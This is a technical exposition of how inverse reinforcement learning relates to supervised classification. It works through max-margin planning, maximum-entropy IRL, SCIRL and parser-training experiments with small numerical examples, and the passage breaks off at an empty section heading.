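# Correspondences between supervised classification and inverse reinforcement learning

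## Classification, Markov decision processes and the search for a reward

Supervised classification and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) both start from examples. A classifier learns from inputs paired with labels, such as photographs paired with the names of the animals in them, and then predicts the label of a new input. IRL starts from a record of an agent's behaviour, such as the routes that drivers took across a city, and looks for a reward function, a numerical measure of the agent's goals under which the recorded behaviour makes sense. Several IRL algorithms are classification algorithms with an unusual choice of features or labels, so the theory of classification provides guarantees about the reward.

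Economists work on the same inverse problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions, which both aim to infer preferences from sequences of choices. The largest real-world application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, and improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

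### Classification with a score function

Let x be an input and y a label from a finite set. Training pairs (x, y) are drawn from an unknown distribution, and the goal is to learn a decision rule that mislabels new draws as rarely as possible. Many classifiers learn a score function h(x,y), which assigns a number to each input-label pair, and predict the label with the highest score. In the linear case, h(x,y) = w·ψ(x,y), where the designer chooses the feature vector ψ and training sets only the weights w. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) needs only linear scores to establish one of the main connections between classification and IRL.

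The most direct measure of a mistake is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 if the top-scoring label is correct and 1 otherwise. Its average is the error rate. When labels tie for the top score, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) takes the one with the highest index, and notes that other fixed rules would lead to similar results. Ties matter here because the central defect of IRL also involves them.

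The 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so gradient methods cannot minimise it, and practitioners train on a smoother substitute. The hinge loss is

max over y′ of (h(x,y′) + ℓ(y′)) − h(x,y),

where ℓ(y′) is 0 for the correct label y and 1 for every other label. It reaches zero only when the correct label beats each rival by at least 1. The log-loss first turns scores into probabilities, p(y|x) = exp h(x,y) / Σ exp h(x,y′), and then takes −log p(y|x) for the correct label. It never quite reaches zero, so a wider lead always lowers it a little. Suppose the correct label scores 2 and its only rival 1.5. The 0-1 loss is 0, the hinge loss 0.5 and the log-loss about 0.47. Swap the two scores and the losses become 1, 1.5 and about 0.97.

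A drawback of the substitute losses is that the 0-1 error can fall more slowly than the loss being minimized. In a comparison in *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026), the excess 0-1 error under the logistic loss (the log-loss with two labels) fell only as the square root of the excess logistic loss, so halving the excess error meant reducing the excess logistic loss to a quarter of its value.

All three losses depend only on differences between the scores of one input. Adding 10 to every score at x changes neither the prediction nor the loss.

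### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It has states s, actions a, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the next state, a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward one step away is worth γ times the same reward now. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it can be deterministic or random.

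The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from s onwards: how good it is to be here, given how the agent will behave. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the same sum when the agent starts with action a and follows the policy only afterwards: how good it is to do this now. For an optimal policy, Q satisfies the Bellman optimality equation,

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[max Q(s′,·)],

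where the expectation runs over the next state s′ and the maximum over the actions there. An action is worth what it pays at once plus the discounted worth of the best continuation. Exactly one Q-function solves the equation, because each application of the right-hand side shrinks the distance between any two candidates by a factor of at least γ. The greedy policy, which takes an action with the highest Q-value in each state, is then optimal.

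A small example has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay", which keeps the state, and "move", which switches it. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and the reward is 1 in B and 0 in A, whatever the action. An agent that remains in B collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. An agent in A gets no reward on its first step and then continues from B, so its value is 0.5 × 2 = 1. This gives Q(A,move) = 1, Q(A,stay) = 0.5, Q(B,stay) = 2 and Q(B,move) = 1.5. The deterministic expert always follows the greedy policy, which moves in A and stays in B. The random expert usually chooses the same actions, moving in A with probability 0.8 and staying in B with probability 0.9.

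The random expert is awkward for the theory. Rawat and Rust point out that an MDP generically has a single best action in each state, so a policy that randomises cannot in general be optimal, and yet most behaviour that anyone records looks random. Economists usually suppose that the agent reacts to circumstances hidden from the observer. The usual move in IRL is to change the objective, so that the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts lead to the same equations when the hidden shocks follow a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution, and that no record of states and actions could tell them apart. One of these equations is the soft Bellman equation,

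Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[log Σ exp Q(s′,·)],

with the sum over actions. The other is the softmax policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a). The log of the sum of exponentials is a softened maximum. It lies between the maximum and the maximum plus the log of the number of actions, so a state with several good options counts for somewhat more than its single best option. The soft equation also has exactly one solution.

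With a reward of 1 in B, the soft equation yields an agent that moves in A with probability 0.62 and stays in B with probability 0.62. The random expert chooses the better action more often than this in both states, and more often in B than in A. A larger reward in B would raise both of the agent's probabilities but keep them equal, because when the reward depends only on the state, the difference in value between the better action and the other is the same in A and B, at half the difference between the two rewards. To reproduce the random expert with a softmax, the reward must therefore depend on the action as well.

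### From behaviour back to reward

In IRL, the learner has the MDP without its reward, together with the expert's policy or a sample of its trajectories, and must find a reward under which the expert is optimal or nearly so. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterising every reward for which a given policy is optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, the condition is that the expert's action in every state must lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to, where the values are those of the expert's own policy. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from Bellman optimality.

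In the two-state world, R(A) and R(B) are the unknown rewards. Under the deterministic expert, V(B) = 2R(B) and V(A) = R(A) + R(B). The expert's action leads to B from either state and the other action leads to A, so the condition is V(B) ≥ V(A), which reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Half of all possible rewards satisfy this. They include all rewards with R(A) = R(B), such as R(A) = R(B) = 0, which give the agent no reason to prefer either action.

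This is the basic defect of IRL. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns zero, so every policy, including the expert's, is optimal. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with noticing it first, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still cites the all-zero reward to explain why the problem is ill-posed. More data would not help, because the calculation above already used the expert's complete policy.

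Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer the reward that most sharply separates the expert's policy from worse ones, which they could find by linear programming. In the two-state world, this means making R(B) − R(A) as large as possible. The rewards must be bounded, because otherwise doubling any solution would improve it. With bounds of −1 and 1, the solution is R(A) = −1 and R(B) = 1. This choice is sensible, but Ng and Russell themselves call such rules heuristics, and nothing in the behaviour favours −1 and 1 over, say, 0 and 0.1.

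Modelling the expert as a softmax agent rules out the zero reward, at least for the two experts here, because a softmax agent with zero reward picks its actions uniformly. However, more than one reward can still explain the expert's behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers three models of the expert (exactly optimal, optimal with an entropy bonus, and softmax over the ordinary optimal Q-values). Under each model, a whole "feasible set" of rewards fits the same policy.

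### Copying the expert without a reward

A machine can learn to act like an expert without recovering a reward. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the expert's state-action pairs, and with finitely many actions it is classification. Rawat and Rust note that it does not assume the expert is optimal at anything. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) include the hinge loss among the common training losses for behaviour cloning and describe the method's main weakness, covariate shift. A small error takes the policy into a state that the expert rarely visited, where there is little training data, so further errors become more likely.

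*Learning from Demonstrations* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2013) bounds how far the clone's value can fall below the expert's. Suppose the clone disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits in the long run. Then, on average over those states, the clone's value is at most 2Rε/(1 − γ)² below the expert's, where R is the largest absolute reward. The bound holds whatever the expert's true reward was, but it is much looser when γ is close to 1, since the factor multiplying Rε is 8 for γ = 0.5 and 20,000 for γ = 0.99.

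Piot and colleagues also compared a classifier with two IRL algorithms on randomly generated MDPs, with γ = 0.99. The classifier did well when they drew the hidden reward at random for every state-action pair. It did poorly, and IRL had the advantage, when the hidden reward was sparse or depended only on the state. They explain that a very informative reward makes long-term consequences matter less, which suits a classifier because it ignores them. IRL's advantage was clearer still when they perturbed the transitions. However, turning a recovered reward into a policy requires solving an MDP, and the experimenters supplied the full transition probabilities for that step, which the classifier did not use.

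Suppose the transitions between A and B change so that "move" keeps the state and "stay" switches it. The clone still chooses "move" in A and never leaves. An agent that has learnt R(B) > R(A), and knows about the change, chooses "stay" in A and arrives in B. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the argument that a reward transfers between settings better than a policy does.

### The dictionary and its gaps

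A classifier that imitates an expert by scoring actions has the same outward form as an agent with a Q-function. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* calls this resemblance curious and builds two IRL algorithms on it.

| Classification | Sequential choice |
|---|---|
| Input x | State s |
| Label y | Action a |
| Score h(x,y) | Q-value Q(s,a) |
| Decision rule: take the highest score | Greedy policy: take the highest Q-value |
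| Training pair | A state and the action the expert took there |

The zero-reward problem arises because a zero reward makes all Q-values equal, so the expert's action is still among the best and the reward satisfies the definition of IRL. Training a classifier penalizes such ties. With two actions and equal scores, every example adds 1 to the hinge loss and log 2, about 0.69, to the log-loss, and a classifier can usually achieve a lower loss. Klein and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to end with all weights at zero, because a classifier with those weights chooses at random among the n actions and errs with probability (n − 1)/n.

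The argument from the error rate is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how the classifier breaks ties and on which states the data contain. The deterministic expert reaches B and never leaves, so its long-run data repeat a single pair, B with "stay". A classifier that scores every action zero and breaks ties in favour of "stay" makes no mistakes on these data. The zero scores would still do badly under the hinge loss or the log-loss.

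The correspondence leaves out time. A classifier's scores can be any numbers, but the Q-values for a given reward must be consistent with one another through the transitions. In the example with states A and B, a table that gives the expert's action a score of 1 and the other action a score of 0 classifies both states perfectly. Read as Q-values, these scores imply that A and B have equal value, since the best score in each is 1. Staying and moving then lead to equally valuable states, so a reward that depends only on the state would give both actions the same Q-value and could not produce this table.

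A reward on state-action pairs can produce it. The inverse Bellman operator, which subtracts the discounted value of the next state from each score, gives +0.5 for the expert's action and −0.5 for the other in both A and B. This rewards imitation but does not reflect that B is the better state. In the rewired world, it would keep an agent in A forever, as cloning does. A reward computed from a good classifier may therefore lack the advantage that motivated the search for a reward.

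Adding a constant c(s) to every score in a state changes no prediction, so even perfect knowledge of the expert's decisions does not determine a Q-function. If the scores are Q-values, however, adding c(s) changes the reward, by the amount known as potential-based shaping. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), a paper on the interfaces through which AI agents act, adds that different rewards, and even different transition laws, can share one set of optimal scores.

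Methods that address these gaps differ in what they classify. Some treat a whole trajectory as the label, while others use single actions. *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013) trains a classifier on single actions, then obtains the reward from its scores by regression. Adversarial methods train a discriminator, a binary classifier that labels each sample as coming from the expert or the learner. Rewards can also be classified. The CATY-IRL algorithm in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) takes a candidate reward, estimates how far the expert falls short of the best achievable return under it, and outputs "true" if the shortfall is at most a chosen threshold.

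## Treating a whole trajectory as the label

A classifier that scores actions one at a time can produce scores that are not the Q-values of any plausible reward. Scoring whole trajectories avoids this. The input is a planning problem, such as a map with a start and a destination, and the label is the route the expert took. Each route's score is its total reward. One reward function determines the scores of all routes, so they are consistent with one another. However, every route is a possible label, and even a small map has more routes than a program could score one by one.

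### Structured prediction as planning

Structured prediction is classification with composite labels, such as a sequence of part-of-speech tags or a parse tree that shows how the words of a sentence group into phrases. The number of possible labels usually grows exponentially with the length of the input. The standard remedy is to define a label's score as the sum of local scores, one for each piece, and to find the highest total by dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and reuses the answer.

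When a program builds a label step by step and each step adds its own score, finding the best label is a planning problem. Neu and Szepesvári (2008) apply this to parsing in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their grammar is a list of rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". Each rule's score is the log of its probability, and a tree's score is the sum of the scores of the rules in it. The best parse is the highest-scoring tree whose leaves are the words of the sentence.

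The states of the corresponding MDP are partial parse trees, starting with a single node that spans the sentence. An action specifies a node without branches, a rule to apply to it, and where to split its words. The next state is the tree with the new branches added, and the reward is the rule's score, or minus infinity if the tree reaches a dead end. In "It was love at first sight", one action splits the verb phrase into "was" and "love at first sight", and another splits it into "was love" and "at first sight". These actions apply different rules and so have different rewards. Episodes are finite and undiscounted. An optimal trajectory builds the best parse, and its total reward is the log-probability of that parse.

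A treebank, a collection of sentences with their correct parse trees, is then a record of expert behaviour, and learning the rule scores from it is IRL. A finished tree does not show the order in which the expert added its branches, so Neu and Szepesvári fix the order by allowing only actions that expand the leftmost open node. This restriction does not change the optimal values.

In the parser, the reward is linear. Each rule has a feature that equals 1 when an action applies that rule and 0 otherwise, and the feature's weight is the rule's score. In general, let r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) is a vector of reward features and θ is a vector of weights. Let Φ(ξ) be the sum of the features along a trajectory ξ, discounted if the MDP has discounting. The total reward of ξ is then θ·Φ(ξ), which is a linear score function with the planning problem as input, the trajectory as label and Φ(ξ)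 as the feature vector. Any method for training linear structured classifiers can therefore also be used to learn rewards.

The analogy also extends to what such training cannot determine. When transitions are deterministic, potential-based shaping shifts all the scores of one input equally. It adds c(s) − γc(s′) to the reward at each step, and the discounted terms cancel in sequence, so every infinite trajectory from a start state s₀ gains c(s₀), provided c is bounded. Comparing trajectories from the same start therefore cannot reveal the change. Only the choice of features can rule out the shaped reward, by leaving no weights θ that express it.

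### Max-margin planning

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) uses a training method from structured prediction to learn rewards for outdoor robots. Such a robot typically has perception software that describes the terrain and a planner that finds the lowest-cost path across a map of costs. Engineers usually translate terrain into costs by hand, adjusting the numbers until the robot behaves well. The paper's method learns this translation from example paths, treating cost as negative reward.

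Each training example i consists of an MDP, the expert's plan ξᵢ and a loss Lᵢ(ξ), which measures how far another plan ξ departs from the expert's. For paths, a natural loss is the number of states on ξ that the expert did not visit. The method looks for weights under which the expert's plan beats every other plan by at least the loss of that plan:

θ·Φ(ξᵢ) ≥ θ·Φ(ξ) + Lᵢ(ξ) for every ξ.

A path that strays by one cell has to score only slightly worse than the expert's, while a path through entirely different terrain has to score much worse. The zero reward fails this test, because it scores all plans equally. Often no weights pass it for all examples, so each example has a slack variable ζᵢ that measures the violation. The full problem is to minimise

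½‖θ‖² + (C/n) Σ ζᵢ, subject to θ·Φ(ξᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ max over ξ of [θ·Φ(ξ) + Lᵢ(ξ)],

where n is the number of examples and C sets the price of violations. The term ½‖θ‖² keeps the weights small, and so does the work of Ng and Russell's bounds on the reward.

The maximum runs over an astronomical number of plans, but a planner can find it if the loss is a sum over state-action pairs. It only has to add the loss of each pair to its reward and solve the resulting MDP. Ratliff and colleagues show that the whole problem is equivalent to a quadratic program whose size grows only linearly with the number of state-action pairs and examples. Even so, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Subgradient Methods for Maximum Margin Structured Learning*, judge it intractable in practice to solve this program directly. They turn to a simpler form. At the solution, each slack variable equals the amount by which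 its constraint would otherwise fail, so the problem becomes the minimisation of

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ { max over ξ of [θ·Φ(ξ) + Lᵢ(ξ)] − θ·Φ(ξᵢ) } + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where λ plays the role of 1/C. The term in braces is the hinge loss with trajectories as labels and a graded penalty in place of 0 or 1. It is convex, but it has kinks where the best plan changes, so it has no gradient there. A subgradient, the slope of any line that touches the function from below, is enough. Let ξᵢ* be the best plan under the reward plus the loss. One step with step size α is

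θ ← θ − α { (1/n) Σ [Φ(ξᵢ*) − Φ(ξᵢ)] + λθ }.

The update raises the weights of features that are more common on the expert's path than on the planner's, and lowers the weights of those that are less common.

In the two-state world, let the only feature mark presence in B, so that θ is the reward in B and the reward in A is zero. The deterministic expert starts in A, moves to B and stays, for a total discounted reward of (0.5 + 0.25 + …)θ = θ. Let the loss be 1, discounted, for every step on which a plan departs from the expert's policy. Staying in A forever then has zero reward and a loss of 1 + 0.5 + … = 2. For θ between 0 and 2, this plan has the highest sum of reward and loss, so the hinge term is 2 − θ. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.5 and a negligible λ, four steps bring θ to 2, where the hinge term vanishes. The learned reward depends only on the state, so in the rewired world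 an agent that knew the new transitions would still go to B. However, the value 2 depends on the designer's choice of loss, and doubling the loss would give θ = 4.

A small constant step size quickly brings θ near the minimum but not all the way to it. Steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the steps, reach the minimum, but more slowly. Ratliff and colleagues also analyse an online version, which sees one planning problem at a time. If some weights satisfy all the margins, the algorithm's total loss over n problems grows roughly as √(n log n), so the average loss goes to zero. Scaling the margin by the loss is important here because if all wrong paths had the same loss, the bound would be much weaker and would grow with the size of the map.

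In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues trained on a single demonstrated path over a satellite image. The learner followed roads in a new region if the demonstrated path ran along a road, and kept to the trees if it ran through trees. In another experiment, they used terrain data from a helicopter's laser scanner to compare the method with a classifier that predicted the next state from local features and the distance and direction to the goal. The classifier predicted the next state correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time, yet its paths matched the expert's poorly and had a much larger loss on held-out terrain. The comparison may understate what the classifier could do, because Ratliff and colleagues found it hard to design good features for it, but it does show that fairly accurate single decisions can add up to a poor route.

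Ratliff and colleagues distinguish their method from IRL because it learns from many maps with different goals and only has to reproduce the expert's output, whether or not the expert is maximising any reward. Neu and Szepesvári answer the point about many maps by treating the separate MDPs as one large MDP with disconnected parts, as they do with the sentences of a treebank. The second difference remains, because good imitation does not show that θ represents what the expert wanted.

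### Five algorithms in one update

Neu and Szepesvári write five IRL algorithms as variants of one update,

θ(k+1) = g(g⁻¹(θ(k)) + α(k)Δ(k)),

where k counts the iterations, α(k) is the step size and Δ(k) is the direction of change. The link function g determines how the change enters. With g(x) = x the update adds αΔ to the weights, and with g(x) = exp(x) it multiplies each weight by the exponential of its entry in αΔ. Let Φ_E be the average feature total of the expert's trajectories and Φ_θ the expected total under an optimal policy for θ.

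| IRL algorithm | Direction Δ | Link g(x) | Matching classifier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | β(Φ_E − Φ_θ − θ) | x | Perceptron with weight decay and a computed step size β |
| MWAL | Φ_E − Φ_θ | exp(x) | Exponentiated gradient |
| Max-margin planning | Φ_E − Φ* − λθ, with Φ* from the plan that maximises reward plus loss | x | Structured support vector machine |
| Policy matching | Gradient that reduces the squared error in action probabilities | x | Least squares on actions, with Q-values as scores |
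| Trajectory-level maximum entropy | Φ_E − average of Φ(ξ) under the model | x | Log-linear model |

The simplest member of the family is the perceptron, which is max-margin planning with no loss and no λ. It finds the best trajectory under the current weights and adds Φ_E − Φ_θ to those weights. If the prediction is already correct, the weights stay the same. Collins trained part-of-speech taggers this way in *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models*.

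*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduces the projection algorithm. If a policy's expected feature totals are within ε of the expert's totals, Φ_E, its value is within ε of the expert's for every linear reward whose weights have absolute values summing to at most 1. The learner can therefore match the expert's performance without knowing which of these rewards is the true one. The algorithm keeps a point Ψ, a weighted average of the feature totals of the policies it has found so far. In each round, it uses θ = Φ_E − Ψ as the reward weights, computes an optimal policy for that reward, and moves Ψ to the point nearest Φ_E on the line from Ψ to the new policy's totals. Abbeel and Ng prove that Ψ comes within ε of Φ_E after a number of rounds that grows roughly as k log k in the number of features k, but they do not guarantee that the algorithm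 recovers the true reward. Another version uses a support vector machine to separate the expert's feature totals from those of earlier policies, an early use of a classifier to tell the expert from the learner.

A learner that matches a mediocre expert will also be mediocre. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, therefore treat the problem as a zero-sum game. One player chooses a policy to maximise its advantage over the expert, and the other chooses the reward weights to minimise that advantage. The weights must be non-negative, so the designer has to know whether each feature is good or bad. The policy player can always do at least as well as the expert, because every reward has an optimal policy. A policy that exceeds the expert on every feature is better under any permitted reward. The number of rounds needed by their algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative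 weights for apprenticeship learning), grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

Both algorithms depend on the units of the features. Neu and Szepesvári's *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* gives a two-feature example in which a policy can match the expert's totals to within ε and still do arbitrarily worse once the features are rescaled. The paper instead proposes policy matching, which measures the squared difference, at each state the expert visited, between the expert's observed action frequencies and the action probabilities of a softmax policy over the optimal Q-values for θ. Each label is a single action, but its score, Q(s,a), includes all the rewards that follow. The gradient of Q(s,a) with respect to θ is the expected sum of future features under the optimal policy for θ, which the learner can compute by treating each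 feature in turn as a reward.

The experiments used 10-by-10 grids with noise added to the features. The mean squared policy error was 0.016 for policy matching with natural gradients, which correct for redundancy among the weights, and 0.247 for the support-vector version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. With ordinary gradients, policy matching's error was 0.138, so much of its robustness came from the optimiser. The squared error is generally not convex in θ, so training can stop at a poor local minimum.

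Trajectory-level maximum-entropy IRL, introduced by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigns each trajectory the probability

P(ξ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all trajectories. Training minimises the log-loss of the expert's trajectories. At the minimum, the model's average feature totals equal the expert's, and of all distributions with those averages it has the highest entropy. In classification this is a log-linear model, and Ziebart and colleagues describe theirs as an extension of the conditional random field, a common log-linear model for sequences. When the best trajectory has nearly all the probability, the update is nearly the perceptron's. Neu and Szepesvári find it debatable whether the method is IRL at all, since its objective never mentions an optimal policy.

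A model that assigns probabilities to actions can favor different routes from one that assigns them to whole trajectories. Suppose three equally good routes lead from one town to another, and two of them share their first road. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. An action-level softmax splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. This effect is called label bias. Ziebart and colleagues tested both kinds of model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, treating the road network as a deterministic MDP with more than 300,000 states. On 7,403 held-out trips, the trajectory model's predicted route covered 78.8 percent of the driver's actual distance, compared with 77.3 percent for the action model, 75.3 percent for max-margin planning and 72.4 percent for always predicting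 the fastest route. They argue that max-margin planning performs poorly when no reward makes the demonstrations clearly better than every alternative, which is common when drivers are inconsistent.

### The Penn Treebank comparison

Neu and Szepesvári trained parsers with all five algorithms and the perceptron on the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, using about 30,000 hours of processor time. They used only sentences of at most 15 words and a simple grammar with 3,392 weights to train. Some algorithms closely resembled existing parser-training methods. Max-margin planning, for example, had essentially the same objective as the method in *Max-Margin Parsing*, by Taskar, Klein and colleagues. Policy matching was new to parsing. The baseline was maximum likelihood, which sets each rule's score from its frequency in the treebank.

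The table gives each method's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds. The scores are in percent, first for one held-out section and then averaged over a ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. All methods except the baseline used regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

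| Training method | Held-out section | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 84.47 | 86.12 |
| Perceptron | 86.73 | 87.25 |
| MWAL | 87.02 | 86.09 |
| Maximum entropy | 87.69 | 88.16 |
| Max-margin planning | 88.11 | 87.91 |
| Policy matching | 88.58 | 88.46 |

On the held-out section, policy matching reduced the baseline's F1 error by 26.46 percent and maximum entropy reduced it by 20.73 percent. Under cross-validation, policy matching reduced the error by only about 17 percent, judging by the mean scores, and did not differ statistically significantly from maximum entropy or max-margin planning, nor did those two differ from each other. All three were significantly better than the perceptron and MWAL. Neu and Szepesvári conclude that the usual practice of testing parsers on a single section can mislead.

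The projection algorithm did worse than the baseline at every training set size, with an F1 of 76.81 on the largest. These results do not fairly test Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which applies to either a random mixture of the policies the algorithm finds or the best of them. Neu and Szepesvári wanted a parser that always returns the same tree for a sentence, so they used the single set of weights that did best on separate development data instead of the mixture.

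### Planning costs and random transitions

All five algorithms have to plan repeatedly. Max-margin planning solves one MDP per training example for every full update, and the projection algorithm and MWAL compute a new optimal policy in each round. The planner for parsing is fast, but its worst-case running time grows with the cube of the sentence length and the cube of the number of grammatical categories. A hundred passes through the treebank took about 8 hours for max-margin planning and 13 for maximum entropy, which used the 50 best parses of each sentence to approximate the sum over all trees. In their paper on policy matching, Neu and Szepesvári call the need to solve MDPs many times a significant barrier to IRL.

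Inverse reinforcement learning matches structured prediction most closely when transitions are deterministic. A sequence of actions then determines the trajectory, so a planner can output a trajectory just as a classifier outputs a label. When transitions are random, an agent can choose only a policy, not a trajectory. Max-margin planning can still be used by comparing expected feature totals, which remain linear in how often a policy visits each state-action pair. The maximum-entropy model is harder to adapt, and Ziebart and colleagues multiply the probability of each trajectory by the probabilities of its transitions, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour.

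This approximation favours gambles. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. The model weights each action by the average of its exponentiated reward, which is e ≈ 2.72 for the safe action and (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19 for the gamble. It therefore predicts the gamble 61 percent of the time, although both actions have the same expected reward. The soft Bellman equation averages over next states before exponentiating, so it gives each action a probability of one half.

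Linear rewards make the score of a trajectory linear in θ. The hinge objective is then convex, as is the log-loss when transitions are deterministic, so gradient steps cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. The features can still be complicated functions of the state. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) extends max-margin planning by learning new features during training, each with an ordinary binary classifier or regression.

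## Classifying actions by expected future features

Methods that label whole trajectories must plan repeatedly, because the strongest alternative to the expert's trajectory could be any other trajectory. SCIRL (structured classification for IRL), which Klein and colleagues introduced in 2012, avoids this by labelling single actions, so it compares the expert's action only with the other actions in the same state. A plain action classifier ignores what happens after the action. SCIRL corrects this by giving the classifier, as input for each action, the features the agent can expect to encounter after taking it.

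### Reward weights as classifier weights

Let the reward depend on the state through features that the designer has chosen, r(s) = θ·φ(s). The expert's Q-function is an expected discounted sum of these rewards. The weights θ are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum:

Q(s,a) = E[Σ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ)] = θ·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = θ·μ(s,a).

The feature expectation μ(s,a) is the vector of expected discounted feature totals when the agent takes action a in state s and the expert chooses every later action. For example, if one feature equals 1 whenever a car is off the road, the matching entry of μ(s,a) is the expected discounted time off the road after taking a in s and then driving like the expert.

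If a linear classifier uses μ(s,a) as its features, its scores are therefore the expert's Q-values under the reward with the same weights. Arora and Doshi describe the Q-function and the reward as sharing one parameter. If the weights give the expert's action the highest score in every state, no single deviation from the expert's policy increases the expected return under that reward, so the policy is optimal for it. The scores are also consistent over time, which an ordinary classifier's scores need not be.

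The algorithm has four steps:

1. Record pairs (sᵢ,aᵢ) of states and expert actions, with states appearing as often as the expert visits them in the long run.
2. Estimate μ(sᵢ,a) for every recorded state and every action available there, including those the expert did not take.
3. Train a linear classifier on the pairs with the score θ·μ̂(s,a), where μ̂ is the estimate.
4. Output the reward θ·φ(s).

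Any classifier with linear scores will do in step 3. Klein and colleagues minimise a hinge loss with a penalty on large weights,

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ { max over a of [θ·μ̂(sᵢ,a) + L(sᵢ,a)] − θ·μ̂(sᵢ,aᵢ) } + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where N is the number of pairs and L is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. This is the objective of max-margin planning with actions in place of plans, so finding the maximum takes a handful of comparisons and no planner.

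In the two-state world with γ = 0.5, suppose one feature indicates state A and the other indicates state B, so θ = (R(A), R(B)). The entries of μ are then the expected discounted times spent in A and B.

| State | Action | μ |
|---|---|---|
| A | move (expert) | (1, 1) |
| A | stay | (1.5, 0.5) |
| B | stay (expert) | (0, 2) |
| B | move | (0.5, 1.5) |

The expert's action scores higher in A if R(A) + R(B) > 1.5R(A) + 0.5R(B), which reduces to R(B) > R(A). The condition in B reduces to the same inequality. This is the strict form of Ng and Russell's condition for the example, so it excludes the rewards that make all actions equally good. A margin of 1 requires R(B) − R(A) ≥ 2, and the smallest weights that achieve it are (−1, 1).

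The reward that generated the behaviour was (0, 1). SCIRL recovers the ordering of these two values, but the gap of 2 between its own values comes from the choice of margin, and the penalty centres them on zero. Adding a constant to both rewards raises all four scores by the same amount, so no classifier could detect it. SCIRL's reward, like the one from max-margin planning, would still lead an informed agent to B in the rewired world.

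### Estimating the feature expectation

Each entry of μ is a Q-function for a reward equal to one feature, so any method that evaluates a fixed policy can estimate it. Evaluating one policy is much easier than finding the best one.

With known transition probabilities, matrix algebra gives the exact answer,

μ(·,a) = Φ + γPₐ(I − γP_E)⁻¹Φ,

where Φ has one row of features per state, Pₐ contains the transition probabilities under action a, and P_E contains those under the expert's policy. The matrix inverse is the costly part, but all features and actions share it, so the whole computation costs about as much as evaluating a single policy.

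Without a model, the learner can estimate μ using temporal-difference methods, which rely on the fact that μ(s,a) equals φ(s) plus γ times the expected μ at the next state, where the expert chooses the action. LSTD-μ, which Klein, Geist and Pietquin introduced in *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning* (2011), writes μ̂ as a linear combination of basis functions and finds the coefficients by least squares from recorded transitions. The transitions can come from another policy, as long as the learner knows what the expert would have done in each next state. Varied transitions help, and Klein and colleagues suggest letting the expert act while occasionally substituting a random action.

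In his doctoral thesis, *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, Klein (2013) tested whether estimating the expected future features, μ, is a bottleneck. He ran two versions of an iterative IRL algorithm on an inverted pendulum. One estimated μ with LSTD-μ, and the other used near-exact values from a simulator. Across 100 repetitions, both versions improved at the same rate as the amount of data increased. Once there was enough data to solve the MDP, which the algorithm has to do in every round, there was also enough to estimate μ.

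A third option is to estimate μ̂ by simulation. SCIRL uses μ̂ only during training, so it needs estimates only at the recorded states. With K simulated runs for each action in each recorded state, this takes K × N × n runs, where n is the number of actions. It requires a simulator that can start in any recorded state, and access to the expert's policy to choose every action after the first.

### The bound on the expert's suboptimality

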